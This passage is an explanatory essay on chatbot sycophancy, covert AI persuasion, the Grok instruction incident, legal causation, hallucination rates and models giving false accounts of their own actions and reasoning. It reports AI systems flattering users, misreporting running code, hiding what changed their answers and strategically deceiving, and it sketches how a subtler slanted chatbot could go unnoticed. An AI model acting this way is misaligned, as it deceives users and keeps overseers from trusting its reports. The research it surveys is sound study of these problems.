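The critical chatbot is an awkward comparison because it told everyone they were wrong. The researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous conflicts, so some people in the live chat may well have been right. Flattery making people stubborn and criticism making them contrite may each explain part of the half-point gap in willingness to repair. How much each contributed would matter to a court, because but-for causation depends on what Ruth would have done without the flattering chatbot, and she would not have consulted one instructed to condemn her.

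Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. To check whether the flattering version was realistic, they also had ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue the same conversations. Both models endorsed users at rates much closer to the flattering version's than to the critical version's.

Some of the same researchers later ran experiments with a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. The study's questions differed from those of Cheng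 and colleagues, so this is only a partial failure to replicate. It suggests that the critical chatbot produced a good part of the original effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues found other effects, all small. In an experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already discussed their problem enough (0.26 standard deviations). They also expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand it (0.18). So Ruth might lose the friend who would have told her to ring. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They spent no less time with other people, and their intellectual humility did not change.

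Other results are also mixed. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports this effect in experiments where people discussed political topics such as gun control. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for the same inflated self-image after three weeks of personal advice and found no significant effect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), even chatbots that the researchers had made unusually sycophantic did not polarise people's choices.

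The published criticism concerns the human answers that the chatbots were compared with. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the experiments establish cause and effect. But Meng doubts that top-rated comments and expert answers resemble the way people really talk to each other, since people flatter one another too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that users often see a chatbot as a neutral outsider, so the study compared it with outsiders who had no stake in the dispute. Judgments from people recruited online gave similar results. Cheng and colleagues say it is an open question whether close friends would also have sided with the user.

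The reply is a good answer if the complaint is that people wrongly take chatbots for neutral advisers. It is less helpful on causation, because if Ruth would otherwise have rung a loyal friend who also thought her sister was impossible, the chatbot changed very little.

Meng also worries that a less sycophantic chatbot would seem less empathetic and so put users off. The tone experiment suggests that chatbots could keep much of their warmth, because a friendly style did not account for the effects on people's judgment. Companies may find it harder to give up the agreement itself. Participants in the live chat rated the flattering chatbot's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. They described it as objective or unbiased about as often as the critical one (in 7 and 8 per cent of written comments). When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people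 try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, so a company that removed the flattery might disappoint more than half of its users.

### How a rational user becomes certain of something false

Suppose Ruth thinks it is an even bet whether her sister behaved badly, and believes the chatbot judges such questions correctly 80 per cent of the time. If Ruth is right, the chatbot should agree with her with probability 0.8, and if she is wrong, with probability 0.2. Agreement is four times as likely in the first case, so by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, each agreement multiplies her odds by 4. After five agreements they are

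4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 to 1

and she is 99.9 per cent sure. But a chatbot that agrees with everyone would have agreed with probability 1 whether she was right or wrong. Each agreement should then multiply her odds by 1/1, and after five of them it is still an even bet. Her arithmetic was fine, but she was mistaken about the chatbot.

A chatbot that flatters only some of the time causes a smaller error. Suppose it agrees automatically in half its replies and gives an honest judgment, correct 80 per cent of the time, in the rest. It then agrees with probability 0.9 when the user is right and 0.6 when she is wrong. Each agreement should multiply her odds of being right by 1.5, so five should raise them from even to about 7.6 to 1, or 88 per cent. Even that is too high, because five replies in one conversation probably repeat the same mistake.

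*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a longer version of this. A user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds she voices an opinion, and the more she believes a claim, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth. When it is impartial, it truthfully reports one at random. When it is sycophantic, it reports the piece of evidence, real or invented, that best supports the opinion she just voiced. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule but assumes every reply is impartial.

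Each reply multiplies or divides the user's odds on the false claim by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Once she has heard twelve more replies for the claim than against it, she is over 99 per cent sure of it, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic delusional spiral. With an impartial chatbot, this happens to fewer than one user in 100. The rate rises with the share of sycophantic replies, and the increase is detectable when one reply in ten is sycophantic. When every reply is sycophantic, half the users end up certain of the false claim, because the chatbot confirms whichever opinion they voiced first. By supporting what a user says, the chatbot makes her more likely to say it again, even though it has no aim of convincing her of anything.

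A ban on false statements reduces the problem without removing it. When the user voices the false opinion, there is a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it. A chatbot that picks supporting evidence whenever it can will therefore give her true but misleading evidence 64 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an impartial one. Ruth's chatbot might keep returning to the birthday her sister did forget, and never mention that her sister was working nights that week. The flattering chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment behaved rather like this, since fewer than one in ten of its messages raised the other person's point of view.

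Chandra and colleagues also simulate a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is during the conversation. She is misled much less often than a user who trusts it. If the chatbot is very sycophantic, she notices and disregards its replies. A moderately sycophantic chatbot can still mislead her more often than an impartial one would, because some of its replies are informative and she is right to give them weight. But if she reasons correctly and starts from even odds, she can reach 99 to 1 in favour of a falsehood in at most about one in 99 conversations, averaged over all the degrees of sycophancy she considered possible. The alarming results come from the user who wrongly trusts the chatbot, so "ideal" in the paper's title needs some qualification. Even so, a small increase in risk can affect many people when hundreds of millions use the product.

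This model of belief leaves out a lot. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot, while Ruth has a husband, colleagues and possibly her sister's side of the story. But the model fits one experimental result well. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, flattery had more effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective, just as agreement is stronger evidence to a user who assumes the chatbot is impartial. The model also explains why a label saying "AI" might do little, since it doesn't show how readily the AI agrees. A warning about flattery would be more relevant.

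### Whether newer models are less sycophantic

The 11 models in *Science* came out in 2024 and 2025. Newer ones have improved on the older kind of test, which checks whether a model accepts a false premise or retracts a correct answer when the user objects. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), four models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored zero for sycophancy on nearly all such tests. The researchers concluded that the tests had become too easy and switched to one for social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's conduct and self-image. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, down from 1.77 for Opus 5. The audit measures unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, so a polite reply that leaves out the sister's side might well pass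 it.

Evidence on advice is less encouraging. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, from July 2026, compared models by release date. All of them offered more considerations for the user's position than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. Recent models are unlikely to accept a plain factual error, such as that Nice is the capital of France, but there is not yet much reason to think they will tell Ruth she is being unfair.

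### Suing over an apology that never came

Ruth has no complaint, since people in her position rate the product highly and intend to use it again. Her sister bears part of the loss, but she never used the chatbot, has not seen the conversation, and probably thinks Ruth is sulking. If she found out and sued, she would have to ask a court to put a value on a month without a phone call.

Suppose she got that far and relied on the letters. Half of the people who read the flattering reply failed to apologise or admit fault, compared with a quarter of those who read the critical one. The probability of causation is

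(50 − 25) / 50 = 50 per cent

which is just short of "more likely than not". This is also the most favourable figure available to her. It comes from imaginary disputes, and the comparison is with a chatbot that took the other side. Set against a neutral chatbot or a loyal friend, the figure would probably be lower.

Third parties can sometimes sue when advice that took the user's side costs them enough. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* describes *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a case in Illinois. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the insurer Nippon in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer explained in a letter that she had signed a release. She uploaded the letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT said yes, and she dismissed her lawyers. According to Nippon's complaint, ChatGPT then drafted a motion to reopen the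 case, and dozens of filings followed across two lawsuits. Nippon is asking the court to stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

Nippon knew it had a problem because the filings kept arriving, and it can add up what it spends on answering them. It also has a legal theory that doesn't depend on sycophancy, since drafting the motion could count as unlicensed practice of law even if ChatGPT had been blunt. Ruth's sister has no filings to use as evidence, and she can't make the same legal argument because taking sides in a family quarrel doesn't require a licence.

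The defect may be the easiest thing to prove. The Stanford article proposes giving a chatbot the same facts twice and changing only what the user seems to want to hear. The tester then changes a fact that ought to matter, such as whether the release was ever signed, to check that the chatbot doesn't just give the same answer regardless of the facts. Anyone with access to the chatbot can do this without discovery. A tester could describe Ruth's quarrel once as Ruth and once as her sister, and see whether the chatbot tells each that she is in the right.

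The consequences are much harder to document, even for the company. Anthropic has searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot undermined users' judgment, as The Decoder notes, but the logs don't show what users did after closing the chat. The company behind Ruth's chatbot would have a record of her asking about her sister, but wouldn't know that she never made the call. To measure this effect, researchers would have to randomly assign different chatbots to people in the middle of a quarrel, then ask the other party whether the person had been in touch.

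## Persuasion the user does not notice

A sycophantic chatbot strengthens opinions its users already hold, but AI can also move people towards new ones. This is covert persuasion when people do not recognise the attempt to persuade them. Experiments from 2026 give very different estimates of its strength. A short session with a biased autocomplete tool moved people nearly half a point on a five-point scale, whereas eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views hardly moved them.

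### Biased autocomplete

Suppose Ruth is writing to her school board about standardised tests. She types "In my view" and pauses, and her writing assistant offers to finish the sentence with a point in favour of testing. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues studied this situation in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Science Advances, March 2026).

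In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which they could accept with the tab key. The researchers had set up these suggestions to favour testing. A third group read the same arguments as a list before they started writing. Afterwards everyone gave an opinion on testing, among unrelated questions that disguised the study's purpose. They answered on a scale from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes" (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*).

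People who wrote with the biased tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not explain the shift. In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people, then weeks later had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who used the tool, which this time ran on GPT-4, again moved towards its position, while the control group's opinions did not change.

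Most people who had help denied that the tool had influenced them, and about three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". In the first experiment, views shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested text. That last comparison is weaker than the others, because people chose whether to accept suggestions, and those who refused may have differed from the control group from the start.

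In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it immediately afterwards. "Nothing helped," the senior researcher Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to find out why writing with the tool changes people's minds. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, or infer their opinions from it. The tool's arguments may also be the ones that come to mind when they answer the survey.

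Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) explain this in more detail in *Reactive Writers*. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant, replaying each session on screen. The suggestions appeared after a pause of a second or two, often before the writer had worked out what to say next. Writers then stopped composing and started checking whether they agreed with the suggestion. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The writers felt in control throughout because they could delete the text. In a separate analysis of 1,291 sessions, people who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even in the parts they typed themselves.

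This may be why the warnings failed. A warning about bias prompts Ruth to look out for claims she disagrees with, and the writers in these interviews were already doing that. But they could not see the points they would have made if the suggestion had not appeared first. Teaching people about AI more generally may work better than a bare warning, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some success.

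### Writing that makes people sound more extreme

Williams-Ceci and colleagues biased their tool on purpose, but ordinary writing assistants change how opinions come across without being told to take a side. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23 per cent of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 per cent of cases.

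About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident with AI help. They also seemed better educated and richer. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make their politics look more extreme. But disclaimers telling a new group that AI tends to do this did not change how often they edited the text or preferred it.

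The harm to any one writer is tiny, and a company would point out that she read the text and approved it. Readers have a stronger complaint because they get a false impression of what other people think. If Ruth's neighbours all use the same assistant to write to the school board, the board may think the town is more divided than it is. In later experiments, people also trusted AI-assisted writers more with real money, and AI-written paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than human ones did. No member of the school board could tell which letters had influenced them in this way or which company's model had produced them, and all three models distorted opinions in much the same way.

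Röttger and colleagues think preference training is the most likely cause of this misalignment. They tried to correct the distortion by generating several versions of each paragraph and choosing the one a trained model predicted would best preserve the writer's stance. That cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. But it also made the writers sound less confident and clear, and the share who preferred the AI's version fell from 59 to 49 per cent. A company that made this correction would give its customers something they like less to protect readers who are not its customers.

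### Eight weeks of covert argument

The autocomplete experiments measured opinions minutes after people had written about the subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

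Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a policy question with two possible answers. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

The autocomplete effect looks closer in size to the effect of the open conversation than to that of the covert one. If answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which would be fairly typical for a divisive issue, the half-point shift from autocomplete is about 0.4 standard deviations. So a tool whose influence people didn't notice shifted their views roughly as much as an open attempt to persuade them, and secrecy alone cannot explain why the eight-week effect was so small.

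Exposure is probably the main reason. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Everyone in the autocomplete experiments wrote about the issue, while many people can use a chatbot for eight weeks without mentioning economic policy. An average shift of 1 point could mean that the covert arguments hardly worked on anyone, or that only one user in 20 properly discussed the policy and those users moved by 21 points. The difference matters in an election year, when more people may bring up politics.

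The covert chatbot may also have had less chance to present facts, which seem to be what makes AI persuasive. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems beat championship debaters and professional canvassers, even when the humans chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. Across four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations, AI's advantage seemed to come from producing more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A chatbot trying to pass as a neutral helper can't easily give that much information whenever someone mentions a topic like taxes.

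Telling people that an AI aims to persuade them does not seem to make it much less persuasive either. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations in which AI talks people out of conspiracy theories. When participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, their belief still fell by 9 points on average, which was not detectably less than in the standard version. The effect shrank sharply only when the researchers stopped the AI from using evidence and reasoned counterarguments.

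Timing may also explain some of the gap between the two kinds of persuasion, since the open conversation came at the end and its effect had less time to fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by some of the researchers who ran the debating experiments, found that 36 to 42 per cent of a conversation's immediate effect remained a month later. At that rate, 21 points would shrink to about 8 or 9, still far more than 1.

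The eight-week experiment let people use the chatbot as they liked, so it is better evidence of how chatbots affect most people's politics today. For the effect of writing about a political issue with a biased assistant, the autocomplete experiments are better evidence. Neither tested what happens when people use a biased assistant for such writing every week.

AI also shows little sign so far of having changed many minds outside experiments, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and Linch (2026) in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. Evidence on behaviour is mixed. In Cheung's *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants found AI advisers more convincing than human ones, but gave no more or less to charity after talking to them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' last experiment, AI that was trying to raise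 donations was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models changed people's opinions when researchers told them to argue for a side, but the effect was indistinguishable from zero when the same models simply gave information. This result is reassuring about accidental political bias in today's chatbots, though it does not cover the kind of distortion that Röttger and colleagues found in writing.

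### What a persuaded voter could prove

Calculating the probability of causation requires a rate, in this case the share of people who hold an opinion. A change of half a point on a five-point scale, or a 5-point rise in average agreement on a 100-point scale, is not a rate, because it could mean that everyone became slightly more favourable or that a few people changed sides. The eight-week experiment provides suitable figures because its results were converted into percentage points on a two-way question.

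Suppose that 50 per cent of people would support a policy without the chatbot, and that covert argument raises this to 51 per cent. The probability that any one supporter owes her opinion to the chatbot is (51 − 50) / 51, or about 2 per cent. If an open conversation raises support to 71 per cent, the probability is (71 − 50) / 71, or about 30 per cent. Both are below the civil standard of proof, which is more than one half. No amount of persuasion could meet that standard from this starting point, because support would have to more than double, to over 100 per cent.

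A plaintiff could have a stronger case if she could prove what she thought beforehand. Suppose that 5 per cent of the policy's opponents would have come to support it anyway, and that the chatbot adds the same 1 or 21 percentage points.

| Group and type of persuasion | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All supporters, covert | 50% | 51% | 2% |
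| All supporters, open | 50% | 71% | 30% |
| Former opponents who switched, covert | 5% | 6% | 17% |
| Former opponents who switched, open | 5% | 26% | 81% |

So a former opponent could perhaps show that an open conversation changed her mind, particularly if her chat log records her old opinion. She would then have to explain why this was an injury, since she found the arguments convincing and presumably thinks her new opinion is correct. Someone whom a chatbot persuaded covertly has a better reason to feel wronged, but a much lower probability of causation, and she probably doesn't know that it happened.

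The total effect can still be large. If a chatbot pushed all 150 million voters the same way and moved the electorate by one percentage point, that would amount to 1.5 million people. The chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each person believed, so its effects on the two sides would partly cancel out. If a one-sided chatbot moved only its opponents by a point, and they made up half the electorate, it would gain 750,000 supporters. Many elections are decided by fewer votes. Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to change the outcome of one.

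A candidate who narrowly lost would be a more motivated plaintiff than any of the voters. She would have a definite loss and would not need to identify the people who had changed their minds, but she would have to show that there were more of them than her margin of defeat. The company's logs might show how many voters in the state had discussed the race with its chatbot, but not how they voted. She would also need a legal claim, and the closest is defamation, which requires a false statement about her. A chatbot that favoured her opponent by selecting true statements would not have defamed her.

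### How users caught Grok

In May 2025, users of the social network X noticed that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up the discredited claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated things, such as a baseball player's salary. In some replies, Grok said it had instructions to accept the claim. Screenshots spread within hours. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic, which broke company policy. The company said it would publish those instructions, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

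No court was involved, and it is hard to see who could have sued, because the people who asked about baseball got an irrelevant answer and lost nothing. Public ridicule worked much faster than a lawsuit could have, but only because the change was so crude that the subject came up in public conversations where it made no sense.

A competent version would have looked more like the chatbot in the eight-week experiment. The instructions could have told Grok to wait until a user raised the subject, use only true statements and leave out those that helped the other side. Each answer would have seemed reasonable by itself, and a user would have had to compare many answers to find the pattern. Publishing the standing instructions would expose this method, but not a bias that a company had trained into the model. The eight-week results suggest such a campaign might not achieve much, but people outside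 the company would have little chance of knowing about it whether or not it worked.

### The free-speech objection

Even if a plaintiff could prove that an AI system had changed her political opinions, the First Amendment would probably block her claim. The Supreme Court has treated damages awards as government restrictions on speech since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), so the First Amendment applies even when the plaintiff is a private person. Political speech has especially strong protection. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Court held that a father could not collect damages from a church that had picketed near his son's military funeral, because its signs addressed matters of public concern. An autocomplete suggestion about the death penalty also addresses a matter of public concern, and it is far less hurtful than those signs.

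There are good reasons for this protection. If companies had to pay when their chatbots persuaded people, juries would have to decide which arguments had been too effective, and they would no doubt be harder on arguments they disliked. Liability might also lead companies to make their chatbots less informative about politics, since the experiments found that AI persuades largely by supplying facts.

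One reply is that a chatbot's output may not be protected speech, because no person chose the words. The judge in the Character.AI case was not prepared to hold that it was protected. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt about social media companies that leave decisions about content to an AI tool. But this reply is strongest when the persuasion is accidental. If a company's managers decide to promote a policy and instruct the chatbot accordingly, the message is theirs, and the company is much more like a newspaper with an editorial line. The exaggerated political paragraphs in Röttger and colleagues' study express nobody's opinion, so it is easier to treat them as a product defect. The law could therefore give more protection to a company that slants its chatbot deliberately than to one that does so by mistake.

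Another reply distinguishes persuasion from manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as avoiding that process by deceiving them. Courts already allow liability for some kinds of deception, such as fraud, so a rule against manipulation would depart less from existing law than a rule against persuasion. But covert persuasion has features of both. Ruth can read every word her writing assistant suggests and delete it if she disagrees, but she doesn't know that its suggestions favor one side. Speakers don't lose protection merely by hiding their identity, since the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995).

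But Ruth has a stronger argument than someone who picks up a leaflet, because she is using the assistant to express her own views and nobody expects a leaflet to be impartial. If the company had advertised the assistant as neutral while secretly instructing it to favour one side, she could complain about the false advertisement without asking a court to judge the political arguments. This is probably the most promising way around the objection. She could recover little money, however, because her loss is at most the price of the subscription, and this approach does not help against a company that never promised neutrality.

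Instead of making companies pay damages, lawmakers could also require them to disclose political instructions. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld disclosure rules for political advertisements by eight votes to one. The European Union goes further and bans some manipulative AI. Disclosure would be easier to defend in an American court, but the autocomplete experiments suggest that telling users about a bias may not protect them from it. Disclosure might mainly help journalists, researchers and rival companies, who would know what to test.

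Defenders of free speech traditionally answer that the remedy for bad arguments is more argument, and there is some experimental support for this. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI systems argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The systems could raise belief in a conspiracy as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. But telling people about the autocomplete tool's bias right after they used it did not reverse its effect on their opinions. Corrections may work better because they answer a particular claim, while a general notice of bias leaves users to work out which of their opinions it affected. To write such a correction, somebody has to know what the chatbot has been telling people. In Grok's case, finding out took a few hours because users were posting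 its answers themselves.

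## False statements that nobody catches

Grok's remarks about South Africa stood out because the users had asked about baseball. A false answer to the user's actual question is much harder to spot. Suppose Ruth's washing machine floods her kitchen. She uploads her home insurance policy to a chatbot and asks whether the damage is covered. The chatbot replies that it has read the policy and that the policy excludes leaks from appliances. The policy actually covers them, but Ruth spends $900 on a new floor and never files a claim.

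### Errors, guesses and misreports

The chatbot may have made an honest error, such as reading an exclusion on page 12 and overlooking the exception on page 31. Or it may have guessed, perhaps because the scanned pages were illegible, and presented what such policies usually say as fact. Its claim to have read the policy would then be a misreport, a false account of what a model did or why it gave an answer.

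An honest error is not deception. The clearest candidate for deception is a misreport, because the record of what the model did contradicts what it told the user. Confident guessing is harder to classify, because the model may have no information that contradicts its answer but still expresses confidence it has no basis for. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the common law that many American courts follow, a person's false statement can be fraudulent even if he didn't know it was false, if he lacked the confidence in it that he stated or implied.

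To tell a guess from a learned error, a tester can ask the same question many times in fresh conversations. A model that has learned something false will tend to repeat it, while a guessing model will often give different answers. To detect a false report of what the model did, the tester needs a log of which files it opened and what code it ran, though the false report could still be a mistake. Better evidence of deception would be written reasoning in which the model states the truth before telling the user something else, or false reports that appear mainly when they get the model a better rating. Ruth sees only the reply, so she can't check the log or the reasoning.

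### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with questions of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent. The firm's November 2026 figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59 per cent.

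These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. If two models each answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59 per cent would mean about 24 false statements and a rate of 4 per cent about two. The measure also includes some honest errors, since it counts wrong answers even when the model had good reason to believe them. Everyday questions are probably easier than those in the test, so users should see fewer false statements than the test suggests.

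Models guess partly because many tests reward it. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses nothing, a guess with one chance in ten of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Artificial Analysis' overall score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8. Developers who care about such a score can train their models to guess less. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* put that older Google model's rate at 88 per cent, though on an earlier version of the test. The gap between companies could also help a plaintiff, who often has to show that a safer design was feasible.

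News is a more ordinary use. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC, found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to The Sofia Globe's *Study*. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed the answers.

That figure overstates how often the assistants said something false, because it includes the 31 per cent of answers with serious sourcing problems, such as a missing attribution. The 20 per cent with major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, is closer to the rate of falsehood. Gemini's total of 76 per cent came largely from poor sourcing. The assistants were also improving. ASIS International notes that on questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 per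 cent in an earlier BBC study to 37 per cent in this one, and developers have since replaced the models.

A reader who believes a wrong news answer usually suffers no loss that a court could measure in money. The broadcaster has more reason to complain when an assistant attributes an invented detail to it, because readers may blame the broadcaster for the mistake. That risk is probably one reason broadcasters paid for the study.

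### False accounts of the model's own work

In April 2025 the research group Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that could not run code but often claimed it had. Asked for a large prime number, the model described the program it had supposedly used. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, it blamed a copying mistake.

In a test that year resembling Ruth's case, OpenAI asked its models questions about charts after removing the charts. o3 still gave confident answers 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5. OpenAI also checked conversations typical of ordinary ChatGPT use for replies that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The share of such replies fell from 4.8 per cent for o3 to 2.1 per cent, or about one reply in 50, for GPT-5 when it reasoned before replying.

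Models also misstate their reasons. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent. In most of these cases, a user who read the reasoning to check the answer would not have learned that the hint had changed it.

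Many of these false statements may be guesses about the model's own work. Transluce pointed out that o3 could not see its reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it had to make up something plausible. Training may contribute, because a rater who can't check whether the model ran the code may reward a false claim that it did as highly as actually running it. But guessing does not explain every case. Ramakrishnan cites a 2024 experiment in which leading models strategically deceived people in simulations, although nobody had told them to or put pressure on them.

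### Whether users notice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. In one experiment, 203 students each discussed five questions about subjects such as physics and probability with an assistant running on GPT-4.5. On the first four questions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer, which was correct and which students were, on average, 95 per cent sure of. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table gives the share who switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

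| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students who learned the correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who got feedback became much warier of the assistant that had misled them, but those without feedback trusted it at least as much as the accurate one (the ten-point difference could easily be chance). Students without feedback were still somewhat discerning. On the first four questions, when the assistant argued for an answer they had initially rejected, they accepted its argument 81 per cent of the time if the answer was true and 48 per cent if it was false. But resisting a false answer didn't make them more suspicious of the assistant later.

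Feedback also did not show people why the assistant was wrong. In an earlier experiment with feedback, participants rated the likelihood that the consistently wrong assistant had made mistakes at 5.7 out of 7 on average, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. The researchers had given it that instruction. So even a user who catches a falsehood may be unable to tell whether it was an error or a deception, and fraud law depends on that difference.

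This test was hard for the students because the assistant was trying to persuade them, they could not look anything up, and they had nothing at stake. Ruth could have rung her insurer. But trust in the assistants started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, and an ordinary chatbot is right often enough that ringing the insurer seems hardly worth the time. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, so a sycophantic chatbot's falsehoods may be especially hard to catch.

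### The refund that Air Canada's chatbot promised

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the discount within a week, but Air Canada refused.

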